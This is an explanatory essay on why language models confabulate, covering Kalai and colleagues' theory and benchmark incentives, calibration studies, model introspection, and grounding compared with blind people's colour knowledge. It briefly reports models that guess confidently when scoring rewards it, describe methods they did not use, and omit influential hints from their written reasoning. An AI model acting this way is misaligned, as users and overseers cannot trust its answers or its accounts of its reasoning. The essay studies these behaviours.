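Hinton prefers to call models' false statements "confabulations" rather than "hallucinations". To hallucinate is to perceive something that isn't there, and a chatbot that gives a wrong date hasn't perceived anything. A page from the University of Southampton describes confabulation as giving a false account that one believes to be true, often because memory damage has left gaps that the person fills with something plausible. The gap-filling fits language models quite well.

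The part about belief is harder to apply because it is unsettled whether models believe anything. "Confabulation" also makes the error sound more ordinary than it is. TeamDay's entry calls it normal human behaviour, but doctors mostly use the word for patients with damaged brains, so, like "hallucination", it is a medical term for something going wrong. "Hallucination" has the advantage that nearly everyone already uses it for a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. Neither word distinguishes an invented chicken from an invented quotation that fits a politician's known views.

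## Why a model invents a birthday

ChatGPT's claim about Gary Marcus's chicken is a common type of error, in which a model supplies a specific detail it has probably never come across. In a simpler example from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, including 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

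The researchers, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that pretraining would produce such errors even if every sentence in the training text were true. They also argue that the errors persist because developers judge models on tests that reward guessing.

### Sorting true birthdays from false ones

Kalai and colleagues start with sorting statements into true and false, which looks easier than answering questions. Suppose that half the statements in a set about birthdays are true ones from the training text, and half are false ones picked at random. A language model can sort them because it gives every statement a probability. If there are $|E|$ possible false statements, the rule is to accept a statement as true when its probability is above $1/|E|$.

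The researchers prove that a well-calibrated model that sorts badly must also write falsehoods:

$$\text{err}_{\text{writing}} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sorting}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

$|V|$ is the number of true statements, which is tiny compared with $|E|$ for birthdays. The last term, $\delta$, measures one kind of miscalibration, the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and how often those statements occur in the training text.

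Suppose the model has never seen a certain man's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. The model rejects every date because 1/365 is just under the cut-off of 1/364. It therefore sorts the false half of the pile correctly and the true half incorrectly, so its sorting error is 1/2. Since it accepts nothing, $\delta$ is zero. The formula then gives an error rate of at least $1 - 1/364$, or 99.7%, when the model writes a date itself. Picking one of 365 dates at random is also wrong 99.7% of the time.

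The proof starts with the false statements the model accepts. Each has a probability above $1/|E|$, so their share of all false statements can't exceed the model's probability of writing one of them. Suppose the true statements it rejects make up 30% of the training text. If $\delta$ is zero, the model gives a total probability of 30% to everything below the cut-off. True statements account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of that, because each has a probability of $1/|E|$ or less. The rest goes to false statements, so the model writes those nearly 30% of the time. Adding the two shares gives the formula, with a factor of 2 because each share concerns only half of the pile.

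Pretraining tends to keep $\delta$ small, because if the accepted statements had too much or too little probability overall, rescaling their probabilities would lower the loss. A model that lacks some facts can therefore avoid errors only by giving up calibration in this sense. A program that looked up a fixed list of facts, did sums, and otherwise answered "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would predict ordinary text very badly. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable. Their proof concerns *base models*, which have had only pretraining.

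### Facts that appear only once

The number of errors a base model makes about birthdays depends on how many birthdays are missing from its training text. Suppose the text mentions birthdays ten times: Albert Einstein's four times, Marie Curie's three times, and those of three obscure people once each. Alan Turing found a way to estimate the chance that the next mention will be of somebody new, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. The estimate is the share of mentions that are of people mentioned only once, which here is 3 in 10.

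To see why, take out one of the ten mentions at random and check whether the other nine include the same person. They will, unless you picked one of the three obscure people. So in 3 cases out of 10, the person would have been new.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only guess at one it has never seen. If users asked about each person as often as the training text mentions them, about 30% of their questions would concern somebody new to the model, and a calibrated base model would get almost all of those wrong. The model may have memorised the birthdays of the three obscure people, who only help to estimate how many others are missing.

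Kalai and colleagues say that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% wrong. Their theorem is more cautious. If $s$ is the share that appears once and $N$ is the number of training examples, then with at least 99% probability

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

With a million examples, the third term is 11.8 percentage points, so an $s$ of 20% guarantees a minimum error rate of only 7.7%, even if $\delta$ is zero. With 100 million examples, this minimum rises to 18%. It can't rise much above $s$, because a calibrated algorithm that the researchers also describe has an error rate of about $s$.

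The theorem assumes that the training text contains no false answers and that each question has one right answer, which people always write the same way. It also assumes that the answers are random and independent, so that knowing Einstein's birthday doesn't help predict Curie's, and that users' questions follow the same distribution as those in the training text. The text may include some "I don't know" answers, which a calibrated model will imitate about as often as they occur.

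Real text breaks all of these assumptions, mostly in ways that should produce more errors. The theorem also places no limit on memory, whereas Chang and colleagues found that what a model gains from one exposure fades. But many of the facts people ask about are not independent. A model can often infer someone's native language from where they grew up, for example, so the lower limit on errors applies much better to birthdays and dissertation titles than to knowledge in general.

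Some hallucinations don't involve a missing fact. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The right answer is 1, but the model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, spells the word out and reliably gets the right count.

### When a guess pays

Post-training could teach a model to admit that it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues think the usual scoring of tests discourages this. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Guessing therefore never lowers a model's average score.

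They propose taking off $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, where $t$ is a confidence threshold stated in the instructions. A model that is right with probability $c$ then gains from answering only if

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad c > t$$

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Answering pays above | Average score for a guess at 20% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.2 |
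| ¼ | 20% | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −7.0 |

(Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.)

Students face the same incentives. Until 2016 the SAT, the American college entrance exam, took off a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options, so blind guessing gained nothing on average. India's medical entrance exam gives four marks for a right answer and takes off one for a wrong one. Each question has only four options, so a blind guess still gains a quarter of a mark on average.

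People respond to such rules much as the arithmetic predicts. In a 2014 experiment by the economist Katherine Baldiga, everyone answered every question when there was no penalty for mistakes, but some people skipped questions when there was one. Kalai and colleagues say that people also learn outside school that making things up is embarrassing, whereas developers judge models mainly by exams. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai's team examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

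The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show how much hallucination comes from scoring. A developer can reward a model for abstaining during training, however public tests are scored, but the model will then lose some points on those tests. Kalai and colleagues expect the lost points to deter developers, and argue that adding a few special tests for hallucination won't help unless the main tests change too.

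### How often current models guess

Recent results only partly support that pessimism. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has a special test of this kind called *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which covers facts in fields such as law, health and business. A model's score is its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. The company also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of questions the model answered wrongly out of all those it didn't get right.

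Google's models have changed most. The Decoder reported a hallucination rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, so when that model lacked the right answer, it nearly always gave a wrong one. The rate is 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but that is unlikely to explain so large a drop. OpenAI's rate fell too, from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, which also got more questions right (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Claude Opus 5's rate, however, rose 14 points to 50% because it answers more often when uncertain, according to The Decoder.

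The model with the most right answers doesn't have the best score. Claude Fable 5.1 gets 68% right and scores 46, so it must get 22% wrong and decline or only partly answer the other 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54, which, together with its hallucination rate, implies about 59% right, 5% wrong and 37% declined or partly answered. Fable leads by nine percentage points on accuracy alone, but Carbon overtakes it once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about half a point. With a penalty of nine points, Carbon would average about +0.2 per question and Fable −1.3. These figures assume that both models would answer the same questions whatever the penalty. Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the threshold partly because a model could then adjust which questions it answers.

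Hallucination rates from different sources can also measure very different things. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra at launch and changed it to 2% the same day. Artificial Analysis gives the same model a rate of 51%, but its calculation excludes every question the model answers correctly.

### The feeling of knowing

To abstain when it should, a learner has to notice that it doesn't know the answer. In 1965 the psychologist Joseph Hart asked students general-knowledge questions. When they couldn't recall an answer, he asked whether they felt they would recognise it, and then gave them a multiple-choice test. They did better on the questions where they had this *feeling of knowing*. People therefore have some idea of what is in their memory even when they can't recall it.

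People can feel that they know an answer just because the question looks familiar. In 1992 Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter had people practise difficult arithmetic problems, then decide in less than a second whether they could remember an answer or would have to work it out. When familiar numbers reappeared with a different operation, people often thought they remembered the answer, although they had never seen that problem.

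Anthropic's researchers found something similar inside Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. The model declined questions about people by default, but activity that signalled a familiar name switched this tendency off. The researchers made up a person called Michael Batkin, and the model declined to say what sport he played. When they artificially turned on the activity for familiar names, it answered that he played chess. They suggest that ordinary hallucinations can happen when a model recognises a name but has learned little else about the person.

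In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether language models can predict when their answers are right. Their largest model had 52 billion parameters, and the probabilities it gave to the options in multiple-choice questions matched how often those options were right. It could also estimate fairly well whether an answer it had proposed was true. The researchers then trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. This also worked, but the predictions were less well calibrated on new types of question.

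Later training can damage this calibration. In 2023 OpenAI reported that the average gap between GPT-4's probabilities and its accuracy on an exam was 0.7 percentage points after pretraining and 7.4 after post-training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says the gap may grow because the models that predict human ratings tend to favour confident answers. It also warns that token probabilities and the confidence a model states in words measure different things.

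Another way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask it the same question several times. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) explains that more varied answers suggest less confidence. DeepSeek's three different dates for Kalai's birthday would have revealed its uncertainty, though a model can also repeat the same mistake every time.

### People and chatbots on the same questions

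People are often poorly calibrated too. In 1977 Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues found that when people said they were completely certain of an answer, they were wrong about a fifth of the time. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared people's confidence with that of chatbots. In one study, 110 people answered 22 two-option trivia questions, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players had hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season. Each chatbot took the same test 100 times. Both the people and the chatbots predicted their scores before the test and estimated them again afterwards.

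| | Right answers (of 22) | Predicted before | Estimated after | Average error of the later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 | 3.7 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 | 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 | 1.4 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 | 2.1 |

Guessing would get 11 right, so people knew almost none of the answers. Afterwards, they thought they had done worse than chance. Three of the four chatbots overestimated their scores, and the fourth, Claude Sonnet, underestimated its own.

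The last column is hard to compare because a hundred runs of one chatbot resemble one person taking the test a hundred times, whereas 110 people differ from one another in both knowledge and confidence. People's average prediction was within half a question of their average score, while ChatGPT's was more than three questions too high.

The contrast was bigger in a drawing game, where people and chatbots looked at 20 quick sketches and guessed what each showed. People got 12.4 right and afterwards estimated 12.9. Gemini 1.5 Flash got fewer than one right on average, yet its estimate rose from 10 before the game to 14.4 afterwards. People's estimates became more accurate after playing, while ChatGPT's became less accurate. Cash and colleagues suggest that people learn from how hard a task felt, which a chatbot can't do. People don't have this advantage everywhere, though. In the trivia study,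 both Claude models' estimates improved after the test and people's didn't.

Calibration also doesn't measure whether someone knows which of their answers are wrong. A person who gives every answer 60% confidence and gets 60% right is perfectly calibrated, even though their confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Cash and colleagues therefore measured how often a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one, where 50% is chance. In the drawing game, people scored 79% and ChatGPT 76%. On the trivia questions, people scored 50% and Claude Sonnet 65%. People seem to have had little basis for their confidence on the trivia, since they were guessing at nearly every question.

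In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on a wider range of questions. The models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. They were overconfident on hard sets of questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern that psychologists have reported in people since the 1970s. It can arise whenever confidence follows difficulty only loosely, so that accuracy falls further than confidence as questions get harder.

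Michael and colleagues varied the difficulty of a question without changing the task. They gave each model a person's sex and an age the person had already reached, then asked it to guess the age at death and say how likely the guess was to be close. They could work out the true probability from official life tables. Models put the chance of being within one year at 34% on average, when the true figure was under 10%. They put the chance of being within twenty years at 81%, when the true figure was 92%.

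On this task, models trained to reason at length had an average calibration error of 3.7 percentage points, compared with 15 for the other models. The life tables may have been in some models' training data. The researchers didn't give the task to people. All the models in both studies now have successors.

A model could be well calibrated without knowing anything about itself, by estimating how hard a question is for anyone and basing its confidence on that. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) tested whether models do this by comparing 20 leading models on six sets of questions. If confidence reflected each model's own knowledge, then a model that was more confident than another about a question should also have been more likely to get it right. Once the researchers removed questions on which all the models agreed, the link between confidence and performance collapsed.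 On factual questions, a single factor shared by all the models explained most of the differences in confidence. So a model's stated confidence may depend heavily on the question and very little on what that particular model knows.

### How did you get that answer?

We can also ask people and models how they reached an answer. In the same 2025 work, Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the sum's approximate size, while another determined that it must end in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

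The tracing used a simplified copy of the model, so it may have missed some steps. But the mismatch isn't surprising, because training didn't require the model's explanation to match its method. The model developed a way of adding while learning to predict sums, and it picked up what people write about adding while learning to predict explanations.

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people's explanations of their own behaviour often work in a similar way. They laid out four identical pairs of stockings and asked passers-by which was the best. Passers-by chose the pair on the far right nearly four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

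In other experiments, observers who only heard about a situation gave much the same explanations as the people who had been in it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups relied on common beliefs about why people do things. Claude's account of carrying the 1 looks like the same kind of error, based on common beliefs from its training text.

The stocking study is weaker evidence than it seems. Ben Newell and David Shanks pointed out in 2014 that people probably looked at the pairs from left to right and kept switching to the latest pair if it seemed no worse. Position would then have affected only the order of inspection, and people might have been right to say that they chose by quality. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report accurately on what is in working memory while they do a task. For example, someone adding on paper usually knows whether they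 carried a 1.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a closer equivalent of the stockings experiment on models. They added hints to exam questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. The written reasoning was therefore more informative about the hints than the passers-by were about position, but it still left out the hint in most cases.

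Models seem to have some access to their own workings. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict how they would respond to simple questions. A model predicted its own responses better than a second model that had been trained on records of those responses, so the first model was apparently using information that wasn't in the records. The advantage disappeared on more complex tasks.

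In 2025 Jack Lindsey at Anthropic tried a more direct test. He added the pattern of activity for a concept to a model while it was running, and asked it whether it detected an unusual thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it almost never reported one when he had added nothing. The concept wasn't in the prompt, so these correct reports must have depended on the model's internal activity. However, no researcher inserts concepts during ordinary use, and detecting one is much simpler than describing the steps of a calculation.

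## Knowing about colour without seeing it

A language model trained only on text can state that polar bears are white, and so can many people who were born blind. These people are the closest human comparison for a learner that has only words, because sight taught them nothing about colour. The philosopher John Locke thought such knowledge would be hollow, because a blind person who had learned that marigolds are yellow could repeat the fact but might take "yellow" to be a texture.

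Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked 20 adults who were born blind, and a similar group of sighted adults, to sort cards naming 30 animals in Braille or print. Participants sorted the cards into piles by shape, skin texture and colour. The researchers then compared how often each group put each pair of animals together. The correlation between the groups, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation, was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for colour. When sorting by colour, sighted people put polar bears with sheep and swans, and pigs with flamingos, but blind people's piles showed no such groups.

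Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly work out what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a flamingo is a bird can infer that it has feathers and wings, but not that it is pink. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour, because sighted participants described their colour piles in a word or two and mostly chose the same words, while their descriptions of shape were long and varied.

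Blind people's mistakes fit this explanation. Half of them said that hippos have fur and 30% said that elephants do, which is a sensible guess about a land mammal. Almost all the sighted participants said that both have bare skin. Most sighted people chose the parrot as the odd one out in shape among a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe, while most blind people chose the giraffe. Inference sometimes worked better than sight. Blind people were more likely than sighted people to say, correctly, that sharks have scales, which are too fine to see easily.

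### Described or worked out?

The argument from colour has a gap, because people may not mention a colour even when it is easy to describe. Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, searched 750 million words of subtitles for the same 30 animals. When speakers gave an animal a colour, it was the typical one only 25% of the time. People mention that an elephant is white because that is unusual, but they have little reason to mention that one is grey. Blind people could therefore rely on descriptions and still do badly on colour. Ostarek and colleagues add that blind people must also learn that an ostrich is a bird, probably from language.

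Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan showed in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge* that a program can learn some of this without any mechanism for inference. Their program learned words by predicting which other words appear nearby. It partly reproduced the judgements of blind and sighted participants and, like the blind participants, learned more about shape than colour. Kim, Elli and Bedny replied in *Reply to Lewis et al* (2019) that blind and sighted people agreed with each other more than with the program, which also attributed feathers to goldfish, a mistake no person made. But the giraffe example is not conclusive, since a program that only tracked which words appear in similar contexts would probably also separate a giraffe from two birds.

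A better test is to ask questions that nobody is likely to have answered explicitly. In 2021 Kim, Bedny and others found that people born blind understand why two bananas are likely to be the same colour (National Eye Institute, *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way*, 2021). Barratt, writing for the British Psychological Society, adds that blind and sighted people drew similar conclusions about completely new objects from their category alone. Yet many blind people don't know that bananas are yellow. They understood how colour works but lacked some of the facts, which is nearly the opposite of what Locke expected.

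In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book, where colour helps to hold a child's attention, and an instruction manual, where it doesn't. All three gave more colours to the objects that benefit from them. Individual blind people's answers correlated 0.59 with the average of a separate sighted group, compared with 0.72 for individual sighted people. GPT-4's answers correlated 0.50 with both blind and sighted people's.

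The researchers also looked at the difference within each pair. On this measure, GPT-4 agreed with blind people (0.60) but not reliably with sighted people (0.23). That suggests that learning from language leaves a recognisable pattern, though 30 pairs is a small sample. The explanations also differed. A sighted person mentioned the colourful fairy tale books at home, while a blind person said that colours grab a child's attention. GPT-4 began its explanation for the manual with "Most I've seen". It had never seen a manual, but people who write about manuals have usually seen some.

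Large models do better than blind people on arbitrary colours. Hauptman and colleagues report that GPT-4 gives brown for aardvarks and pink for axolotls, a kind of salamander. A model that reads trillions of words can learn from the few sentences that state obvious colours, which a person who hears a few hundred million words may never hear. Smaller models sometimes call bananas green, probably because writers are more likely to mention a banana's colour when it is unusual.

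### The octopus on the cable

A model could give all the right answers about yellow without meaning anything by the word. *Grounding* is the connection of words to what they stand for, through perception and action. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad explained the problem by asking how someone could learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Each definition would only lead to more unfamiliar symbols. Some words must therefore get their meaning in another way, and people can then learn many others from descriptions. Someone who knows horses and stripes by sight can learn that a zebra is a striped horse and recognise the first one they see. In *Language writ large*, a dialogue with ChatGPT, Harnad maintains that LLMs completely lack this grounding. He suggests that some of their apparent understanding comes from constraints that language itself has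 at a large scale.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument in 2020 with a thought experiment. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the speakers. It handles small talk well. Then the other speaker reports that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus can't give useful advice because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

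Current chatbots can give sensible advice about bears. This counts against the octopus story as a prediction about what a text-trained system can do, at least on subjects people have written about. (The octopus had only two people's messages to learn from.) But Bender and Koller's main claim doesn't depend on that prediction. They define meaning as a relation between words and what speakers use them to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They argue that nobody can learn this relation from text alone, because text contains only one side of it, the words.

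One reply is that a speaker can get the connection from other people. The philosopher Hilary Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but when he said "elm" he still meant elms, because some people in his community could tell them apart. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model's words might refer to things in the same way, since its training text comes from people whose words already do. But speakers may have to intend to use a word as others do, and it is unclear whether models have intentions. The reply also leaves open how much a model knows, since people can refer to elms while knowing hardly anything about them.

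Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, accept that models use a connection between words and the world that people have made, but they don't count this as grounding. They describe a person as having two routes to the world, one through what others have written and one through experience. A model has only a version of the first. In their view, the model gets around the grounding problem without solving it. The two sides agree about most of the facts and disagree mainly about whether this borrowed connection is enough for meaning.

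Another reply is that text contains more information about the world than Bender and Koller allow. People describe orange as between red and yellow because that is how the colours look, so a learner can recover some of the structure of colour from the words. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked GPT models how similar various colours, sounds and tastes were. The answers correlated with people's in all six datasets, and those about colour reproduced the colour wheel. Language also conveys associations between colours and other qualities. Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2025), in *Learning about color from language*, note that many people born blind link red with hot and blue with cold, much as sighted people do.

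Some evidence of this kind is easy to overrate. Stanford University (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 overwhelmingly linked the made-up word "gricker" with green. One of the researchers compared this to synaesthesia, but the letters the two words share seem a simpler explanation.

Knowing how colours relate to one another also isn't enough to work out which word names which colour. If every hue on the colour wheel moved a third of the way round, orange would still lie between red and yellow. A learner could rule out many such shifts because the real set of colours isn't perfectly symmetrical (the most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue). But it would still need at least a few direct links between words and colours to connect these relations to anything it could see.

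### How much do you experience "flower" by smelling?

*Symbols and grounding in large language models* treats this partly as a question for experiments. If a text-only model's concepts can't be told apart from those of a learner with senses, grounding makes little difference to the tasks in question. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) had four models rate about 4,400 words and compared the results with existing ratings by thousands of people. Seven of the rated features, such as how pleasant or how easy to imagine something is, weren't tied to a particular sense or body part. Six concerned the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five concerned actions with parts of the body.

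GPT-4's ratings of words correlated with people's average ratings at 0.93 for pleasantness and 0.91 for ease of imagining, but at 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for actions with the hand and arm. Ratings of how exciting or calming a word is don't fit this pattern, with a correlation of only 0.64.

Xu and colleagues also compared the words' positions relative to one another. Pasta and roses both have a strong smell, but pasta is more like noodles once taste and touch count too. For each group of features, they treated a word's ratings as coordinates and measured the distance between every two words $x$ and $y$:

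$$d(x,y) = \sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - y_i)^2}$$

They then correlated each model's distances with those of each person. The averages were:

| Model | Features not tied to a sense or body part | Senses | Bodily action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| PaLM | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Gemini | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

These figures are lower than the earlier ones partly because individual people's ratings are noisier than averages. The two OpenAI models lost almost nothing on the senses but a lot on action, while the two Google models did badly on both. To see how well one person predicts another, the researchers returned to single features. On all seven features in the first group, GPT-4's ratings were no further from a typical person's than other people's were. The same was true for four of the six senses but only two of the five kinds of action. Xu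 and colleagues suggest that writers seldom describe movements, or that knowledge of movement depends more on having a body.

They classed GPT-3.5 and PaLM as text-only, and GPT-4 and Gemini as trained on images too. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for features closely linked to vision, including touch, and the strength of that link explained about 70% of the variation in improvement. For Gemini and PaLM it explained 26%. This pattern fits the idea that training on images helps, but GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in ways that OpenAI hasn't disclosed. Hauptman and colleagues describe the version of GPT-4 they used, released the same summer, as trained only on text. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4's advantage wasn't specific to vision. So training on images probably narrows the gap, but this comparison can't establish by how much.

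All four models date from 2023 or early 2024, though Xu and colleagues report that the later DeepSeek-V3 did about as well as GPT-4. Fine-tuning a model on some of the human ratings can considerably improve its other ratings, according to *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*. Perhaps the model already had much of the information and needed to learn how people use the scale. The task also tests only knowledge about people. When the researchers asked how much the model itself experienced each word, it kept responding that it had no body, so they asked how much human beings do instead.

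### Peeling a banana in the dark

Blind people can learn about actions by performing them, which a text-only model cannot do. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* describes an experiment in which blind and sighted people acted out words in silence. Blind people produced fewer gestures than sighted people for animals and for objects too big to handle, but as many for things people use with their hands. For "banana", people in both groups might start by peeling one. Someone who has never learned that bananas are yellow can still know how to peel them. Xu and colleagues' models did worst on this kind of knowledge about bodily action.

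Touch may also explain part of the result for animals, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully rule this out. Locke thought that a blind person could learn a statue's shape from a description because they had already felt shapes, but that they couldn't learn its colour this way. A blind person who hears that a ball is round can connect "round" to something they have held, just as Harnad's reader connects "zebra" to a horse. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* tested whether blind people draw on other senses in this way by having them rate words for their links with touch, hearing, smell and other senses.

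The comparison with blind people shows that people can know a lot about a property, and reason well about new cases, without perceiving it. A model's lack of eyes therefore doesn't by itself make its statements about colour meaningless. But blind people learn about colour using language they have already connected to the world through touch, hearing and action, and they can ask other people about it. No human group lacks all the senses, so no experiment on people can show how much a learner could understand from text alone. Even Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing before she was two, learned what "water" meant when her teacher spelled the word into one hand while water ran over the other.

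### Models that take images

Developers can give models some of what text leaves out. The leading models now accept pictures, and some also accept sound and video. For a while this helped surprisingly little with simple perception. In 2024 Xingyu Fu and colleagues collected visual questions that people can answer almost at a glance, such as which of two marked points is closer to the camera. People got 96% right and GPT-4 with vision got 51%, compared with 38% for guessing.

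A 2025 experiment by An Vo and colleagues suggests one reason. They edited pictures of familiar things, such as by giving an animal an extra leg or the Adidas logo a fourth stripe, and asked models to count the legs or stripes. The models did very well on the original pictures but averaged only 17% on the edited ones, and most of their wrong answers were the usual number. This resembles the blind participants' belief that hippos have fur, since in both cases the answer came from general knowledge about that kind of thing. Unlike the blind participants, however, the models had a picture to look at and often answered as if they didn't.

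Models have struggled with physical common sense too. In 2025, Florian Bordes and colleagues at Meta showed models short videos, some of which contained impossible events, such as an object vanishing while hidden from view. People spotted these almost perfectly, but most models did about as well as guessing. Earlier that year, another Meta team had found that a network trained to predict missing parts of videos could tell possible from impossible events 98% of the time on an older, simpler test, while chatbots that accepted video scored near chance. Video can therefore teach a network some basic physics, but adding video to a language model doesn't guarantee that it will learn the same thing.

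Models have improved much since then, so these scores shouldn't be taken to describe current models. But perception is still a weak point, even on questions that are easy for people. Errors of perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, a test that Kelly and colleagues at Google published in November 2026.

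## Learning from sources that may be wrong

People who were born blind learn about colour from what others say, and sighted people learn most other things that way too. Most people who can name the capital of Australia have never been there. A model learns nearly everything in its weights from what people write, and a good deal of that writing is wrong. Psychologists use the term *source monitoring* for keeping track of where information came from and using that to judge it.

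### Children choose whom to believe

Four-year-olds can use a person's past accuracy to decide whom to believe. *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers* (Koenig and Harris, 2005) reported three experiments with 119 children. In the first, children watched one person name familiar objects correctly and another name them wrongly, for example by calling a cup a dog. The two then gave different names for an object the children had never seen. Four-year-olds preferred to ask the person who had been right before, and accepted the name that person gave the new object. Three-year-olds showed no preference, although in the second experiment they trusted someone who knew the names of objects over someone who admitted not knowing them.

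Koenig and Harris suggested that three-year-olds have trouble because they don't yet understand that someone can believe something false, but the task may have been hard to follow. *Choosing your informant* (Corriveau and Harris, 2009) describes an easier version by Pasquini and colleagues (2007), in which each speaker stayed in the same place, the experimenter repeated what both had said, and children saw four objects named instead of three. In this version, three-year-olds trusted a speaker who had named all four objects correctly over one who had named all four wrongly. When one speaker was right three times out of four and the other only once, four-year-olds still favoured the more accurate speaker, but three-year-olds didn't. The younger children seem to distrust anyone who makes a mistake, while the older ones seem to compare how many mistakes each person makes.

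Ronfard and Lane (2019), in *Children's and adults' trust in and impressions of inaccurate informants*, point out that children rarely have to choose between two informants in everyday life. Usually they have only one, and young children can be very trusting of a single informant. In 2010 Vikram Jaswal and colleagues had an adult repeatedly tell three-year-olds that a sticker was under the wrong cup, and most kept believing her for eight rounds. To discount a claim later, children also need to remember who made it, and the preschoolers in Stoyell and colleagues' experiment often failed to remember.

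### Repeating a claim makes it seem truer

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, had students rate how sure they were that each of 60 statements was true. The statements were plausible, but most students wouldn't have known whether they were true. The students did this three times, two weeks apart, with some statements repeated each time. On a seven-point scale, the average rating of the repeated statements rose from about 4.2 to 4.7, for false statements as well as true ones. The average for the other statements didn't change.

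People are more likely to believe a statement they have seen or heard before, which psychologists call the *illusory truth effect*. In 2010, Alice Dechêne and colleagues reviewed 51 studies and found a moderate effect, typically 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. The usual explanation is that people find a repeated statement easier to process and take the ease as a sign of truth. This habit makes some sense, because a question usually has one right answer and many possible wrong ones, so an answer that keeps coming up has a decent chance of being right.

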